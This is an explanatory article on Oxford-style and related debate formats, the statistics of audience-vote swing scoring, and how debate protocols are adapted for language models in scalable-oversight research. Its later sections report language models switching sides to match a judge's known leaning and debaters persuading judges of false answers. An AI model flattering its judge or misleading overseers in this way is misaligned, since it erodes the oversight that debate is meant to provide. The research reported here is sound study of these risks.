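# Oxford-style debate and its use as a template for debates between AI systems

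## How an Oxford-style debate works

An Oxford-style debate is a formal contest over a fixed statement, called the motion. The proposition speaks for the motion and the opposition speaks against it. Some organisers call the sides For and Against, or PRO and CON. The speeches have time limits and a set order, and the audience votes to decide the winner. The name comes from the Oxford Union, a student debating society. In the United States, a broadcast debate series has made a modified version familiar since 2006. AI researchers have borrowed from that series, and from two kinds of student competition, for debates between language models.

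### The Oxford Union

Students founded the Union in 1823, when the university still barred them from discussing certain subjects, including theology. Its main debates are on Thursday evenings in term. A committee decides on the motions during the vacation and words them as resolutions of "This House". In autumn 2017, for instance, members debated whether this House had confidence in the government and whether it would give up on the ideal of true love.

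According to the Oxford Union, the first speaker for the proposition opens the debate and introduces the other participants. The first speaker for the opposition then introduces that opening speaker and begins the case against the motion. Each side has three or four speakers, most of them invited guests, and the sides alternate. Since the proposition starts, the opposition normally speaks last.

Ordinary members can also give short "floor speeches", though their timing varies. The Oxford Union's *Michaelmas 2017* (2017), a printed programme for the term, reserves time for them just before the final speaker on either side. ECGI's *Oxford Union-style debate*, a set of notes for speakers from about 2005, puts the floor debate after only one speech from each side and ends with an optional rebuttal by each side's first speaker.

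Members vote once, at the end of the debate, by leaving the chamber through one of two doors, marked "Ayes" and "Noes", much as members of the House of Commons do. The side with more votes wins.

The rules of conduct are the Forms of the House, which make up the Oxford Union's *Standing Order B2*. Members address their remarks to the Chair and refer to one another as "The Honourable Member" instead of by name. The main speakers learn in advance how much time they have, and the Secretary warns them as it runs out. Anyone who wants to interrupt has three legitimate ways to do it:

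- A procedural motion concerns the running of the meeting, and members must move it in accordance with the Union's rules.
- A point of order draws the Chair's attention to a breach of those rules, such as a slanderous remark that a member wants the speaker to withdraw. It takes precedence over everything else.
- A point of information offers the speaker a fact. The member stands up and waits, and must sit down again if the speaker will not give way.

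Speakers never have to give way to a point of information. A speaker with a weak case can therefore decline every question, though doing so looks evasive. The standing order also restricts these points to information rather than opinion, but members are less strict about that in practice.

*Debate commentary*, a report in the student newspaper Cherwell, describes a fairly typical debate, held on a no-confidence motion after the 2024 general election. The two sides alternated through eight speeches. Students opened for both sides, and current and former members of parliament made most of the later speeches. One member used a point of information to ask an argumentative question, whether Labour owed its victory to tactical voting. Tobias Ellwood, a former Conservative MP, defended the Labour government because he had accepted his place while his own party was in office and the Union would not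 let him change sides. The motion failed, with 71 votes for and 116 against.

Nobody had polled the room beforehand, so any number of the 116 may already have supported the government when they arrived. The Union's vote shows what the House thinks at the end of the evening, which is all the society needs, but it is a poor measure of who argued better. According to the ECGI notes, winning votes can take a lot more than good logic, and a few jokes or anecdotes often help.

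### The broadcast version

When researchers write "Oxford-style", they usually mean the rules of Intelligence Squared US, a debate series now called Open to Debate. According to the Rosenkranz Foundation's *Open to Debate*, the foundation started the series in 2006, bringing over a programme that had already succeeded in London. Public radio and television distributed it across the United States. The series appeals to researchers mainly because its archive includes both transcripts and audience votes. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) uses a collection of 108 debates from September 2006 to September 2015, each with two or three experts per side. The debates average about 12,800 words.

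Open to Debate's *What Is The Oxford-Style Debate Format?* gives the order of events, and the archive supplies the timings:

1. **First vote.** Before hearing any arguments, members of the audience record electronically whether they are for the motion, against it or undecided. The organisers keep the figures back until later.
2. **Opening statements.** Each debater speaks for 7 minutes, alternating between the sides. Debaters usually prepare these statements ahead of time. There is no separate rebuttal period, though speakers may answer the other side as they go.
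3. **Discussion.** The debaters argue with one another directly while a moderator puts questions and keeps them to the subject.
4. **Audience questions.** Members of the audience question the debaters about the motion. Zhang and colleagues treat this and the previous stage as a single round of around 30 minutes.
5. **Closing statements.** Each debater has 2 minutes.
6. **Second vote.** The audience votes again, with the same three options.

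With two debaters a side, these timings come to 28 minutes of openings, 30 of discussion and 8 of closings, so close to half of the arguing is unscripted. The discussion also changes what debaters talk about. Zhang and colleagues picked out the words that most distinguished each side's opening statements and tracked them through the rest of the debate. Once the discussion began, each side used its own favoured words much less and its opponents' words more, though debaters still spent more of the discussion on their own points than on their opponents'.

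The winner is the side whose numbers have "changed the most" between the two votes, as the moderator John Donvan told Slate (2015). This change, called the swing, is measured in percentage points of the audience. In a debate on the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", the proposition gained 20 points and the opposition 5. Both could gain because undecided people had taken a side. The before-and-after vote is meant to separate the effect of the debate from the opinions people brought with them, but the swing alone does not show how well it does this.

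The American broadcast version differs greatly from the Union's practice. The Union decides the winner by the final vote, so a side can lose supporters during the debate and still win. Under the broadcast rule, the side that gains the most support wins, even if it finishes well short of a majority. The Union has no free discussion, only speeches and the interruptions a speaker chooses to accept, whereas a broadcast moderator can press a debater who has avoided a question. Members of the Union's audience may also make speeches from the floor, while the broadcast audience asks questions. Every debater in the broadcast version speaks formally twice and can use the closing statement to respond to points raised since the first speech.

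British debating societies sometimes poll the audience before the debate. The Cambridge Union's *Debating Guide Cheat Sheet* (2026) recommends that hosts invite guests to vote Aye, Nay or Abstain as they arrive, let the audience make floor speeches between rounds, and then hold a final vote. This combines the two patterns.

### British Parliamentary and policy debate

AI researchers also borrow from competitive student debating, where trained judges, not the audience, decide the winner. The two most important formats are British Parliamentary debate, which university students use at their world championships, and policy debate, a long-established American form.

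| | Oxford-style (Open to Debate) | British Parliamentary | American policy debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | Two, of two or three debaters | Four, of two debaters; two teams on each side | Two, of two debaters |
| Speeches | A 7-minute opening and a 2-minute closing from each debater | Eight speeches of 7 minutes, one from each debater | Four constructive speeches of 8 minutes, then four rebuttals of 5 minutes |
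| Direct exchange | About 30 minutes of discussion and questions | Points of information of up to 15 seconds | 3 minutes of cross-examination after each constructive speech |
| Preparation | Openings usually written in advance | 15 minutes, without outside help | Research on one topic for a whole school year |
| Decision | Audience, by swing | Adjudicators, who rank the teams first to fourth | A judge or panel, which picks one winner |

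The rulebook for British Parliamentary debate is the *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023) of the World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC). Senior judges first compiled it for the 2015 championships, and WUDC has kept revising it, most recently for 2026. Each side has two teams that compete with each other, so one team arguing for the motion can come first while the other comes last. The opening team speaks in the first half of the debate and the closing team in the second. The closing team must add something new that is consistent with what its opening team said.

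Points of information work differently here than at the Union. A debater may offer one only between the first and sixth minutes of an opponent's speech, and it can be a question, a comment or an argument. The speaker still chooses which to accept, but under the manual each speaker should take at least one, and judges may penalize a speaker who accepts none.

*Debating at Oxford Schools* (Puthucheary and Gyula, 2025) explains that judges take on the persona of an "ordinary intelligent voter", somebody who follows the front pages and knows the basic ideas of various academic subjects. They must set aside any expert knowledge, even if it bears on a statistic a speaker cites, and they cannot look anything up during the debate. A false figure can therefore influence the decision if no opponent makes a good case against it. This rule is reasonable for a contest in persuasion, because it stops the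 result from depending on which expert is judging, but it is poorly suited to finding out what is true.

An argument that nobody answers does not automatically count as proven, either. Puthucheary and Gyula note that British Parliamentary debate has no principle of concession, so judges still have to ask how convincing an unanswered argument was. They do, however, refuse credit for an entirely new argument in the last speech of the debate, when the other side can no longer reply. (Their guide is for the Oxford Union's own competition for schools. That contest uses the British Parliamentary format, with speeches cut to five minutes, so even at the Union "Oxford" debating does not always mean Oxford-style debating.)

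Policy debate relies more on evidence. In the version the National Speech & Debate Association describes for American schools, the affirmative team proposes a specific plan under a broad topic, such as more spending on transport infrastructure, and the negative team argues against adopting it. Debaters read out "cards", which are word-for-word quotations from published sources, each with a citation and a one-line claim at the top.

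Teams build their cases in the constructive speeches. After each one, an opponent asks questions for three minutes, and the speaker may not refuse to take them. In the rebuttals, teams narrow the debate to the arguments that matter most. The speaking order reverses for the rebuttals, so the negative team gives two speeches in a row in the middle of the debate and the affirmative team speaks last. NCFCA's *Team Policy Speaking Order and Times*, from another American league, lists the same 8-minute constructive speeches and 3-minute cross-examinations.

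By convention, teams may not introduce new arguments in the rebuttals, because opponents would have too little time to answer them. Most judges relax this for the first affirmative rebuttal, which has to answer whatever the negative team has just added. Policy debaters also treat an argument the other side ignored as conceded, whereas British Parliamentary judges would still weigh it. The concession rule means a team can win by making more points than its opponents have time to answer, even if some are poor.

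Organisers combine all these parts freely. DRUID, an academic conference, runs debates with four constructive speeches of 12 minutes and four rebuttals of 3 minutes, in the order that policy debaters use, and the audience votes before and after, as at Open to Debate. *Oxford-style Debates in Telecommunication and Computer Science Education* (2022) describes a different format, usually with four people on each side, each with a specific role, and a chairperson called the Speaker of the House. When a paper describes its method as an Oxford-style debate, a reader can assume there are two sides and a motion, but has to look up how the speeches run, whether debaters can question each other and who picks the winner.

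### Two uses with language models

Researchers use these formats with language models either to measure how well a model argues or to help a judge decide which of two models is right. To measure how well a model argues, they can choose a motion with no agreed answer and record which model wins, preferably after each has argued both sides. *AI Safety via Debate*, a 2018 paper by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposed the second use as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, on the theory that it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one. To test that theory, experimenters need questions whose answers they know and the judge does not, and they count how often the judge reaches the correct answer. If a model persuades the judge of a false answer, it has shown that it argues well, but the debate has failed as a method of supervision.

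## What the audience vote measures

Comparing votes from before and after the debate removes most of the head start a popular side would otherwise have. But the result still depends on how opinion was initially divided and on whether people vote honestly the first time.

### The scoring rule

A side's swing is the change in its share of the whole audience, undecided people included:

**swing = share after the debate − share before the debate**

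The side with the larger swing wins. If the proposition goes from 40% to 45% and the opposition from 35% to 43%, the opposition wins by 8 points to 5, although more people still agree with the proposition. The undecided share falls from 25% to 12%, which accounts for both gains.

In *Winning a Debate*, an analysis of Intelligence Squared US results, O'Connell explains why a single final vote would not be enough. An hour of argument seldom overturns firm opinions on contested subjects, and the side that started ahead in that series usually finished ahead, apart from a few debates with very large swings.

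People calculate swings in different ways. In *Mainstream Media Slain in Canada*, Taibbi describes winning a debate in which support for the motion rose from 48% to 67%. That is a swing of 19 percentage points, but Taibbi reports 39%, which is the gain divided by the original 48%.

An analysis of 119 debates that Open to Debate published leaves out undecided people and compares each side's share of the remaining votes. On that measure, the winning side gained 10.3 points on average. Leaving out the undecided can change the result. Suppose an audience goes from 20% For, 60% Against and 20% Undecided to 30% For, 70% Against and none undecided. Both sides have gained 10 points, a tie under the broadcast rule, but the proposition's share of decided voters has risen from 25% to 30%.

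### How a side can persuade better and still lose

The swing measures how many people a side gained overall, without adjusting for how many it had a chance to convert. O'Connell illustrates this with an example from a statistician who posts on Stack Exchange as whuber. An audience starts at 20% for, 60% against and 20% undecided, and ends at 30% for, 40% against and 30% undecided. The proposition gains 10 points and the opposition loses 20, so the proposition wins easily.

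The table gives one set of individual changes that would produce this result in an audience of 1,000. Two of the totals are off by 2 because the percentages are rounded.

| Vote before | People | For after | Against after | Undecided after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 200 | 62 (31%) | 72 (36%) | 66 (33%) |
| Against | 600 | 174 (29%) | 258 (43%) | 168 (28%) |
| Undecided | 200 | 64 (32%) | 72 (36%) | 64 (32%) |
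| **Total** | **1,000** | **300** | **402** | **298** |

The opposition persuaded 36% of the people who were initially For, while the proposition persuaded 29% of those who were initially Against. The opposition also did better among the undecided, by 36% to 32%. It still lost the debate because it started with 600 supporters and the proposition started with 200, so 174 people switched to the proposition and only 72 switched to the opposition. O'Connell compares this to Simpson's paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines as an association in a population that disappears or reverses within its subpopulations.

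The same totals could also result if 100 Against voters moved to For, another 100 became undecided and everyone else stayed put. In that case the proposition would have been more persuasive by any standard. Readers cannot tell the two cases apart from the published shares, because four of the nine cells in the table can still vary even when all the row and column totals are known. One reader made this complaint in a comment on a debater's post at Econlib (2020) and asked for the full three-by-three table and the number of voters.

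Suppose nobody is undecided and the debaters are evenly matched, so each side converts the same fraction, *c*, of the other side's supporters. If *F* and *A* are the starting shares for and against the motion, the proposition's swing is *c* × (*A* − *F*). This is negative whenever the proposition starts ahead, so the side with more initial support loses.

This could explain the result of a debate in Toronto in June 2023 on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. About two-thirds of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a win for the opposition with a swing of 3 points. The swing would have been the same if each side had converted 9% of the other's supporters. A 3-point swing from that starting position is therefore not much evidence that the opposition was more persuasive, though it may have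 been.

O'Connell points out that counting conversion rates instead could give the win to a side that lost support during the debate. It also implies that a long series of even debates would push any audience towards a 50/50 split, which is a strange result to expect from good arguments. The conversion rate is the better measure of how persuasive a debater was to a typical listener, while the swing is better for showing which way the audience moved overall.

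### Results from 88 debates

From 2012, Intelligence Squared US also published how many people moved between each pair of categories. O'Connell collected 88 debates and compared the swing rule with a stricter one, under which a side wins only if it converts a larger proportion of its opponents and a larger proportion of the undecided. If each side is ahead on one of these, neither side wins. In six debates the two rules gave opposite winners.

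| Motion | For / Against / Undecided before (%) | Proposition's swing | Opposition's swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe spaces are dangerous (2018) | 57 / 25 / 18 | −1 | +10 |
| Preserve net neutrality (2018) | 60 / 23 / 17 | 0 | +8 |
| Legalize assisted suicide (2014) | 63 / 11 / 26 | +4 | +11 |
| Break up the big banks (2013) | 35 / 19 / 46 | +13 | +20 |
| Cutting the Pentagon's budget is a gift to our enemies (2013) | 20 / 58 / 22 | +9 | +8 |
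| The GOP must seize the center or die (2013) | 63 / 14 / 23 | +2 | +14 |

In all six debates, the side that started behind won on swing and the side that started ahead won on conversion rates. The clearest case is the debate on safe spaces, where the proposition converted 44% of its opponents and 39% of the undecided, against 26% and 33% for the opposition. The opposition still won on swing, because 26% of the For voters was about 15% of the audience, while 44% of the Against voters was only 11%.

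O'Connell also looked at debates in which one side started with a large lead. The proposition began with at least 60% in seven debates and lost six of them on swing. Three of those six losses are in the table above.

The sample is small, and O'Connell searched it for patterns instead of testing a prediction made in advance. It does establish that reversals happen in real debates, at a rate of about one in fifteen in this archive. The evidence that the six losses in seven reflect a real pattern is much weaker. A fair coin would come up heads at least six times in seven tosses about 6% of the time, and O'Connell found no similar pattern when the opposition had the large lead.

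A formal test gave a stronger result but has the same weakness. O'Connell compared the proposition's swings in the 11 debates where it started at 55% or more with its swings in all the others, using the Kruskal-Wallis test, which checks whether one group tends to rank higher than another. If the starting share made no difference, a gap this large would turn up less than once in 200 tries (p = 0.0042). But O'Connell chose the 55% cut-off after seeing the data, so the p-value overstates the evidence. Popular motions may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to the scoring.

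O'Connell still thinks a big lead is very likely a handicap. But most sides start with between 20% and 50% of the audience, and the plots show no obvious bias in that range, so the rule works reasonably well for a broadcast. Conversion rates have the opposite problem. A side that started with at least half the audience nearly always won by that measure, partly because it had so few opponents that a handful of converts was a large proportion of them.

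### Do unpopular positions have an advantage?

Several economists who take part in such debates have complained that the vote favours the underdog. In *Why Refuse To Debate*, Robin Hanson found that in the first 27 Intelligence Squared US debates, the side with less initial support almost always gained. Hanson guesses that giving both positions equal time makes them seem more equally plausible to the audience. If so, people who hold the popular view would do better to refuse to debate.

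Alex Tabarrok, in *Debating Economics* (2009), plotted the same debates using only decided voters. Tabarrok's starting point is that people should not be able to predict which way new information will move them. If the teams are equally good on average, an audience that arrives split 30/70 should also leave split 30/70 on average. Instead, the minority tended to grow. Tabarrok considers two explanations:

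- **More people can leave the larger side.** If 10% of each side switch, the larger side loses more people. Tabarrok doubts this because it would push every question towards an even split, whereas the world does reach consensus on many things, such as the moon not being made of cheese.
- **People who say they are undecided are lying.** In one debate, 30% of the audience claimed to have no view on whether it is wrong to pay for sex. Tabarrok finds it hard to believe that so many people had gone years without making up their minds and then did so that evening.

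The argument against the first explanation is not very convincing, because organisers choose motions that capable people can defend from both sides, not motions such as "the moon is made of cheese". The second explanation is incomplete. Lying would help the underdog only if the people hiding their views were more evenly divided than the people who admit to theirs, and Tabarrok gives no reason to expect that.

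Another, simpler possibility is that undecided people split evenly between the sides. This raises the minority's share of decided votes even if nobody lies or changes sides, as it did when 20/60/20 became 30/70/0. On Tabarrok's graph, this effect looks the same as a real advantage in persuasion.

Tabarrok's suspicion about undecided voters is still a serious problem for using the swing to measure persuasion. In the debate on breaking up the big banks, 46% of the audience said beforehand that they were undecided, and the two sides gained 33 points between them. If many of those people already leaned one way, the organisers counted them as persuaded when they had only revealed a view they already held.

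The longer record partly supports Hanson. Across 119 debates at Open to Debate, unpopular positions tended to gain support and popular ones to lose it, especially on science and technology. On economic and political questions, a popular position was about as likely to gain as an unpopular one. Equal speaking time cannot fully explain this, because debaters get it on every subject. How firmly people hold their opinions probably matters too, since the median shift towards the winner was 15.3 points on science and technology but only 7.6 on politics.

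Bryan Caplan makes the strongest form of this objection in *Krikorian-Caplan Debate Results* (2020), written just after he won a debate on immigration. He says that someone who defends a position nobody agrees with at first "cannot lose". That debater's share of the vote cannot fall below 0%, but the debater still loses if the other side gains more. For example, if an audience moves from 0% for, 60% against and 40% undecided to 5% for, 90% against and 5% undecided, the proposition gains 5 points and the opposition gains 30, so the proposition loses by 25 points.

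If no one starts out For, the opposition can gain votes only from the undecided. Caplan is therefore right when everyone starts out Against, because the proposition can then do no worse than tie. But an unpopular side can lose in an ordinary audience, where a fifth or more are undecided.

Caplan also argues that repeating arguments the audience knows well gains nothing, because the first vote already reflects them. Subtle arguments that take a long time to explain won't gain much either, because listeners won't follow them. The best way to win votes is to say something that the audience rarely hears, can grasp at once and would like to believe. Caplan gives the example of telling young Democrats that immigration could hurt poor Americans, and considers the point superficial but effective. If Caplan is right, the swing rewards debaters for finding arguments that are new to a particular audience,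 whether or not the arguments are good.

### Insincere votes and self-selected audiences

A before-and-after vote is also easy to manipulate. A supporter of the opposition can vote For at the start and Against at the end, and the organisers will record a convert. This adds one vote to the opposition's gain and subtracts one from the proposition's, so each person who does this moves the margin by two votes, or one percentage point in an audience of 200. A supporter who pretends to be undecided at the start moves it by one vote.

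The Soho Forum, a New York debate series that uses the same scoring rule, faced this problem after a debate on 8 December. Someone on the opposition's side had published a Substack note suggesting that supporters game the vote, and the opposition then won by 2.43 points. In an audience of 200, three people following the suggestion would have been enough to produce that margin.

Gene Epstein, who directs the forum, defends the method in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*. He believes that most people vote sincerely and that insincere votes tend to cancel out because both sides have them. Only a few subscribers read the note, and Epstein has no evidence that any of them came and voted, but the forum still labels the result "open to question". Epstein treats any margin under 5 points as a tie, which covers 14 of the forum's 60 debates, though the nominal winner still receives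 the prize.

The 5-point margin is a sensible precaution, but Epstein does not derive it from the number of voters, and a small audience would need a wider one. Insincere votes are also least likely to cancel out when only one side has called for them. Epstein's best defence is that the vote is mainly there to add drama, and that the real judges are the tens of thousands of people who watch or listen later. That is reasonable for entertainment, but it does not help a researcher who wants to use the result as data.

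The forum's app avoids a common error by counting only people who vote both times, so latecomers and people who leave early cannot change the shares.

The vote also depends on who attends. Mart (2020), in *Winning a Debate at The Soho Forum*, tallied the forum's early results and found 22 wins for the opposition, 15 for the proposition and two draws. The opposition's lead came entirely from debates in which one side argued a libertarian position, and libertarian positions won 16 of the 21 such debates that had a winner. In the remaining debates, each side won eight, which suggests that the opposition's lead was not due to speaking last.

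One Econlib commenter's explanation is that the forum probably attracts libertarians, and that those who attend are likely to be surer of their views than the people who come despite disagreeing. The doubtful people, who are the easiest to move, are then mostly on the non-libertarian side. An audience like this could favour the popular side, the opposite of what Hanson found, so there may be no single correction for the starting vote that works everywhere.

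Asking people how confident they are, as the same reader suggests, would help. A three-way vote misses a listener who goes from certainty to serious doubt without changing sides, but counts one whose slight change of mind is just enough to change their vote. Robert Rosenkranz, who founded Open to Debate, often hears from people who were surprised to find the other side's arguments respectable but don't show up in the swing because they voted the same way twice.

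### What winning sides do differently

Despite these problems, researchers have used the votes to study what makes debaters persuasive. Zhang and colleagues, who compared how the two sides' vocabulary changed during 108 debates, wanted to know whether winners use the discussion differently from losers. They defined two kinds of words:

- **Talking points** are the distinctive words from each side's opening statements, 20 per side. In the debate on millennials, the proposition's included "debt" and "boomer", and the opposition's included "volunteer" and "economy".
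- **Discussion points** are words that a debater introduces during the discussion and the other side then uses at least twice. Only about ten words per debate qualify. When the opposition called millennials "digital natives", for instance, the proposition replied that people from the previous generation had founded the companies that made them so.

Eventual winners took up more of their opponents' discussion points than losers did (p < 0.01). They also moved further away from their own talking points, but that difference was small and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08). Three annotators read a sample of 50 cases to see how debaters used the points they took up. Debaters challenged the point in 26 cases and supported it in seven, and four cases were unclear. Contesting what the other side says therefore seems to go with winning, although the measure also counted the other 13 cases, in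 which the speakers were not really discussing the same idea.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to predict the winner of each debate with a simple statistical model trained on all the others. The model was right 63% of the time, or 65% when training also selected the most useful measures. Since the two sides had won almost equally often, guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the model predicted about 14 to 16 more of the 105 debates correctly. Predictions based on laughter and applause were right 60% of the time, and those based on the number of words each side spoke were no better than chance.

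In *Winning on the Merits*, Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) tested whether the side with the better arguments tends to win. They used 118 debates from the same archive, including nearly all of those that Zhang and colleagues had used. They divided each debate into topics, about 14 on average, and their model labeled each topic strong or weak for each side. In a debate on abolishing the death penalty, for example, the execution of innocent people was a strong topic for the proposition. About a third of the topics were strong for both sides.

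The model predicted 73.7% of winners, compared with 66.1% for a similar method that used the same language features without the topic labels. Winning sides also had a higher proportion of strong topics than losing sides (59.5% to 54.5%), but this gap means less than it appears to. The training data didn't mark which topics were strong. The model inferred those labels while learning to predict winners, and the researchers calculated these percentages after training it on every debate. A topic is therefore labelled strong partly because it resembles the topics that winners talk about.

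Human ratings are better evidence because the raters did not know the results. Three people read the arguments from 20 debates and rated 44.4% of the winners' topics as strong, against 30.1% of the losers'. The raters did not agree very well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They also read the debaters' own words, so a skilled speaker could have made a weak topic look strong. Even if the ratings are right, a strong topic is a persuasive one and may not be true.

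Neither paper shows that a losing side would have won by behaving like a winner, because nobody assigned debaters at random to contest more points or choose different topics. Good debaters may do these things and also persuade people for other reasons, such as being clear or likeable. Taking on opponents' points is also easier for the side with the better case, and a side with a weak case may have good reason to change the subject.

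Zhang and colleagues argue that scoring a debate by comparing two votes separates its effect from the audience's prior opinions, but O'Connell's results suggest that it does so only in part. Suppose that underdogs tend to gain more support and also have to spend more time answering the popular view. They would then win more often and contest more points, even if contesting those points persuaded nobody.

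*An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022), a study of online debates, cites earlier evidence that how far a listener and a speaker agree on major political issues also helps predict the listener's vote. To find out what a tactic does, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the motion, the speakers and the starting opinions the same. This is hardly possible with invited experts and a live audience, but it is easier with language models. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025), which also polled people before and after each debate, ran each motion a second time with the sides exchanged.

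## How the rules are rewritten for language models

To stage a debate between language models, researchers write a protocol, which consists of a set of written instructions, called prompts, and a program that sends them to each model in turn. Most rules of human debate have a counterpart in the protocol, though some work differently when no one is physically present.

### From the chamber to the program

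Time limits become limits on words or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A 7-minute opening at Open to Debate is about 1,000 words at an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, but models usually get far fewer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) gave each debater three turns of about 200 words. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cut each turn to 100 words to keep human judges' attention. The resulting debates are about 600 words, a twentieth of the average in the Open to Debate archive. In 100 words, a debater can hardly both build a case and answer the opponent's.

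Models often exceed length limits, so the 2026 prompts include a rule of thumb (a short paragraph is about 100 words) and ban closing summaries, since more rounds will follow. A program can also count the words and reject a speech that is too long. Length limits matter because model judges tend to prefer longer arguments. TreeDebater, the debating system in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, limits speeches by time instead. Openings last 4 minutes and closings 2, and a controller adjusts each statement to fit.

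The program also does the Chair's job of calling the speakers. A model has no record of its last turn unless the program supplies one, so every call repeats the rules, the debater's side and the transcript so far. The Google DeepMind study *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also let debaters reason before each speech in a private section that the judge never saw. This is the nearest equivalent to a human team's preparation time and whispered notes. A simple program can enforce a word limit, but it cannot tell whether a speech is slanderous or off the subject. Points of order therefore disappear unless researchers have another model rule on them.

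Points of information change more, because the opponent sees a model's speech only when it is finished and so cannot interrupt it. Protocols designed for direct exchange add a round of written questions, which is closer to cross-examination in policy debate. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush et al., 2025) presents DeepDebater, which produces the speeches, cross-examinations and rebuttals of a policy debate and lets people step in at any stage.

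Protocols can also force debaters to engage with each other. Some require a debater to answer pressure questions directly, and some require it to quote the opponent's exact claim before replying. Quoting prevents a debater from answering a distorted version of the claim, though the debater can still choose the weakest claim to quote. Judges can also ask questions, as a broadcast moderator does. Kenton and colleagues left out judges' questions because an earlier experiment had found that they did not help human or model judges.

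A judge model, a panel or a group of hired raters replaces the audience. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had five independent raters read each debate. The raters named a winner, scored 11 qualities from 0 to 100, and gave their own position on the motion before and after reading. This method measures who argued better separately from whether anyone changed their mind, which the swing in a broadcast debate's audience vote cannot do.

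A before-and-after vote is harder to interpret when the judge is a model. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, the judge chose between two statements and gave its confidence from 0 to 100, then read the debate and answered again. The program pasted the first answer into the second prompt because the model would not otherwise have access to it. This matches the situation of a human voter, who remembers the first vote, but it may make the judge more likely to repeat its answer. Getting the second answer from a fresh copy of the model would avoid this, though the experiment would no longer follow one judge from start to finish.

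Researchers also cannot create an audience by asking one model a hundred times. In the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, the judge model picked the same side of a given question in about 85% of its verdicts, even though the debaters and their arguments varied. A hundred copies of that judge would behave much more like one listener who rarely changes sides than like a hundred people. For some of their later panels, the researchers gave each copy a different demographic profile, but a profile does not guarantee that the model will judge as a person with that background would.

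Judges in British Parliamentary debate must set aside expert knowledge. Under a similar rule in the 2026 prompts, the judge must rely only on its prior belief and the arguments in the transcript. The researchers cannot fully enforce this rule because a model, like a person, cannot discard its knowledge at will.

Finally, the program assigns the sides, and researchers run each motion again with the sides swapped to cancel the advantage of the easier side. They can also swap the order in which the judge reads the speeches, which cancels any preference the judge has for the speech printed first or last. The 2025 experiments did both with four models. Each of the six possible pairs debated every question twice, once with each assignment of sides, for a total of 12 debates per question. The judge read each debate in both orders and so gave 24 verdicts per question.

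Kenton and colleagues concluded that randomizing the reading order is enough, because using both orders made no significant difference to judges' average accuracy. This is reasonable when averaging over many questions, since a preference for one position helps the right answer about as often as it hurts. But someone comparing two models on a single motion can't average out that preference and should use both orders.

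### Why debaters may not concede

Human debaters can admit that an opponent has a point, but prompts for models often forbid it. In the 2026 experiments, every turn's prompt includes the instruction "You are not allowed to concede or abandon your assigned statement."

Developers train models to be agreeable and truthful, so a model that reads a sensible objection is inclined to accept it. If both debaters end up agreeing, the judge has nothing to decide. Earlier prompts were more relaxed. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), for example, let AI debaters choose whether to "cede or challenge objections" and revise their claims as they went.

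A debater can also concede without appearing to, by keeping its assigned wording but changing what it means. Carro and colleagues worried that truthful models would drift towards a shared position in this way. In one of their debates, about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, the true statement was that the policy restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it focused on exploratory research. A debater assigned the false statement could grant that supersonic airliners were already flying and merely stress how much research was going on, which its opponent might accept.

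To prevent this, the researchers added an "argumentation requirement". The debater must argue throughout from a broader claim, here that supersonic aircraft have never existed, even if that conflicts with what it knows. The two sides then disagree, but only because one is required to defend a claim it has strong evidence against.

Banning concessions keeps the debate a proper contest but makes it less honest. The judge would learn a great deal if a debater could give up when its case collapsed. Under the ban, a debater with a hopeless case argues as firmly as one with a good case, so the judge learns nothing from its persistence. Nor can the judge tell from its speeches what the model would answer if asked directly. A milder rule would let debaters concede individual points as long as they kept to their side, as good human debaters do.

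Assigned sides also depart from the original idea. The hope behind the 2018 proposal for AI safety via debate was that debaters would find telling the truth to be the best way to win. A debater assigned a false answer and forbidden to concede cannot use that strategy. Kenton and colleagues therefore also studied what they call open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it would have given on its own and the opponent argues for the other. They suggest a further version in which both debaters choose freely and may choose the same answer.

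However, letting a model choose its side does not guarantee that it will argue for its own position. In 2025, Carro and colleagues asked four models for their positions on 300 moral and contested questions and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently across rewordings. They then gave a model a description of a judge who leaned towards the opposite side and let it choose which side to argue. The models frequently switched to the judge's side, but they rarely switched when they had no information about the judge.

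The same debates suggest that models argue less persuasively against their own beliefs. If so, a debate with assigned sides would favour whichever debater agreed with its side. But the judge was also a language model, and its verdicts depended much more on the question than on who was debating. If it shared the debaters' opinions, they would have won more often when defending those opinions, however well they argued. Another model compared individual arguments and rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant, which makes it more plausible that the judge favoured opinions it shared.

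### What each debater can see

Turn order determines which speeches a debater can answer. If debaters A and B each make one speech per round and take simultaneous turns, neither sees the other's speech until the round is over. With sequential turns, A goes first and B reads A's speech before replying.

| Round | Simultaneous turns: A and B see | Sequential turns: A sees | Sequential turns: B sees |
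|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The motion | The motion | The motion and A's first speech |
| 2 | Both speeches from round 1 | Both speeches from round 1 | Both speeches from round 1 and A's second speech |
| 3 | All four speeches from rounds 1 and 2 | All four speeches from rounds 1 and 2 | All four earlier speeches and A's third speech |

Speeches are "simultaneous" if each debater writes without seeing the other's speech, so the program can call A before B as long as it withholds A's speech until B has finished.

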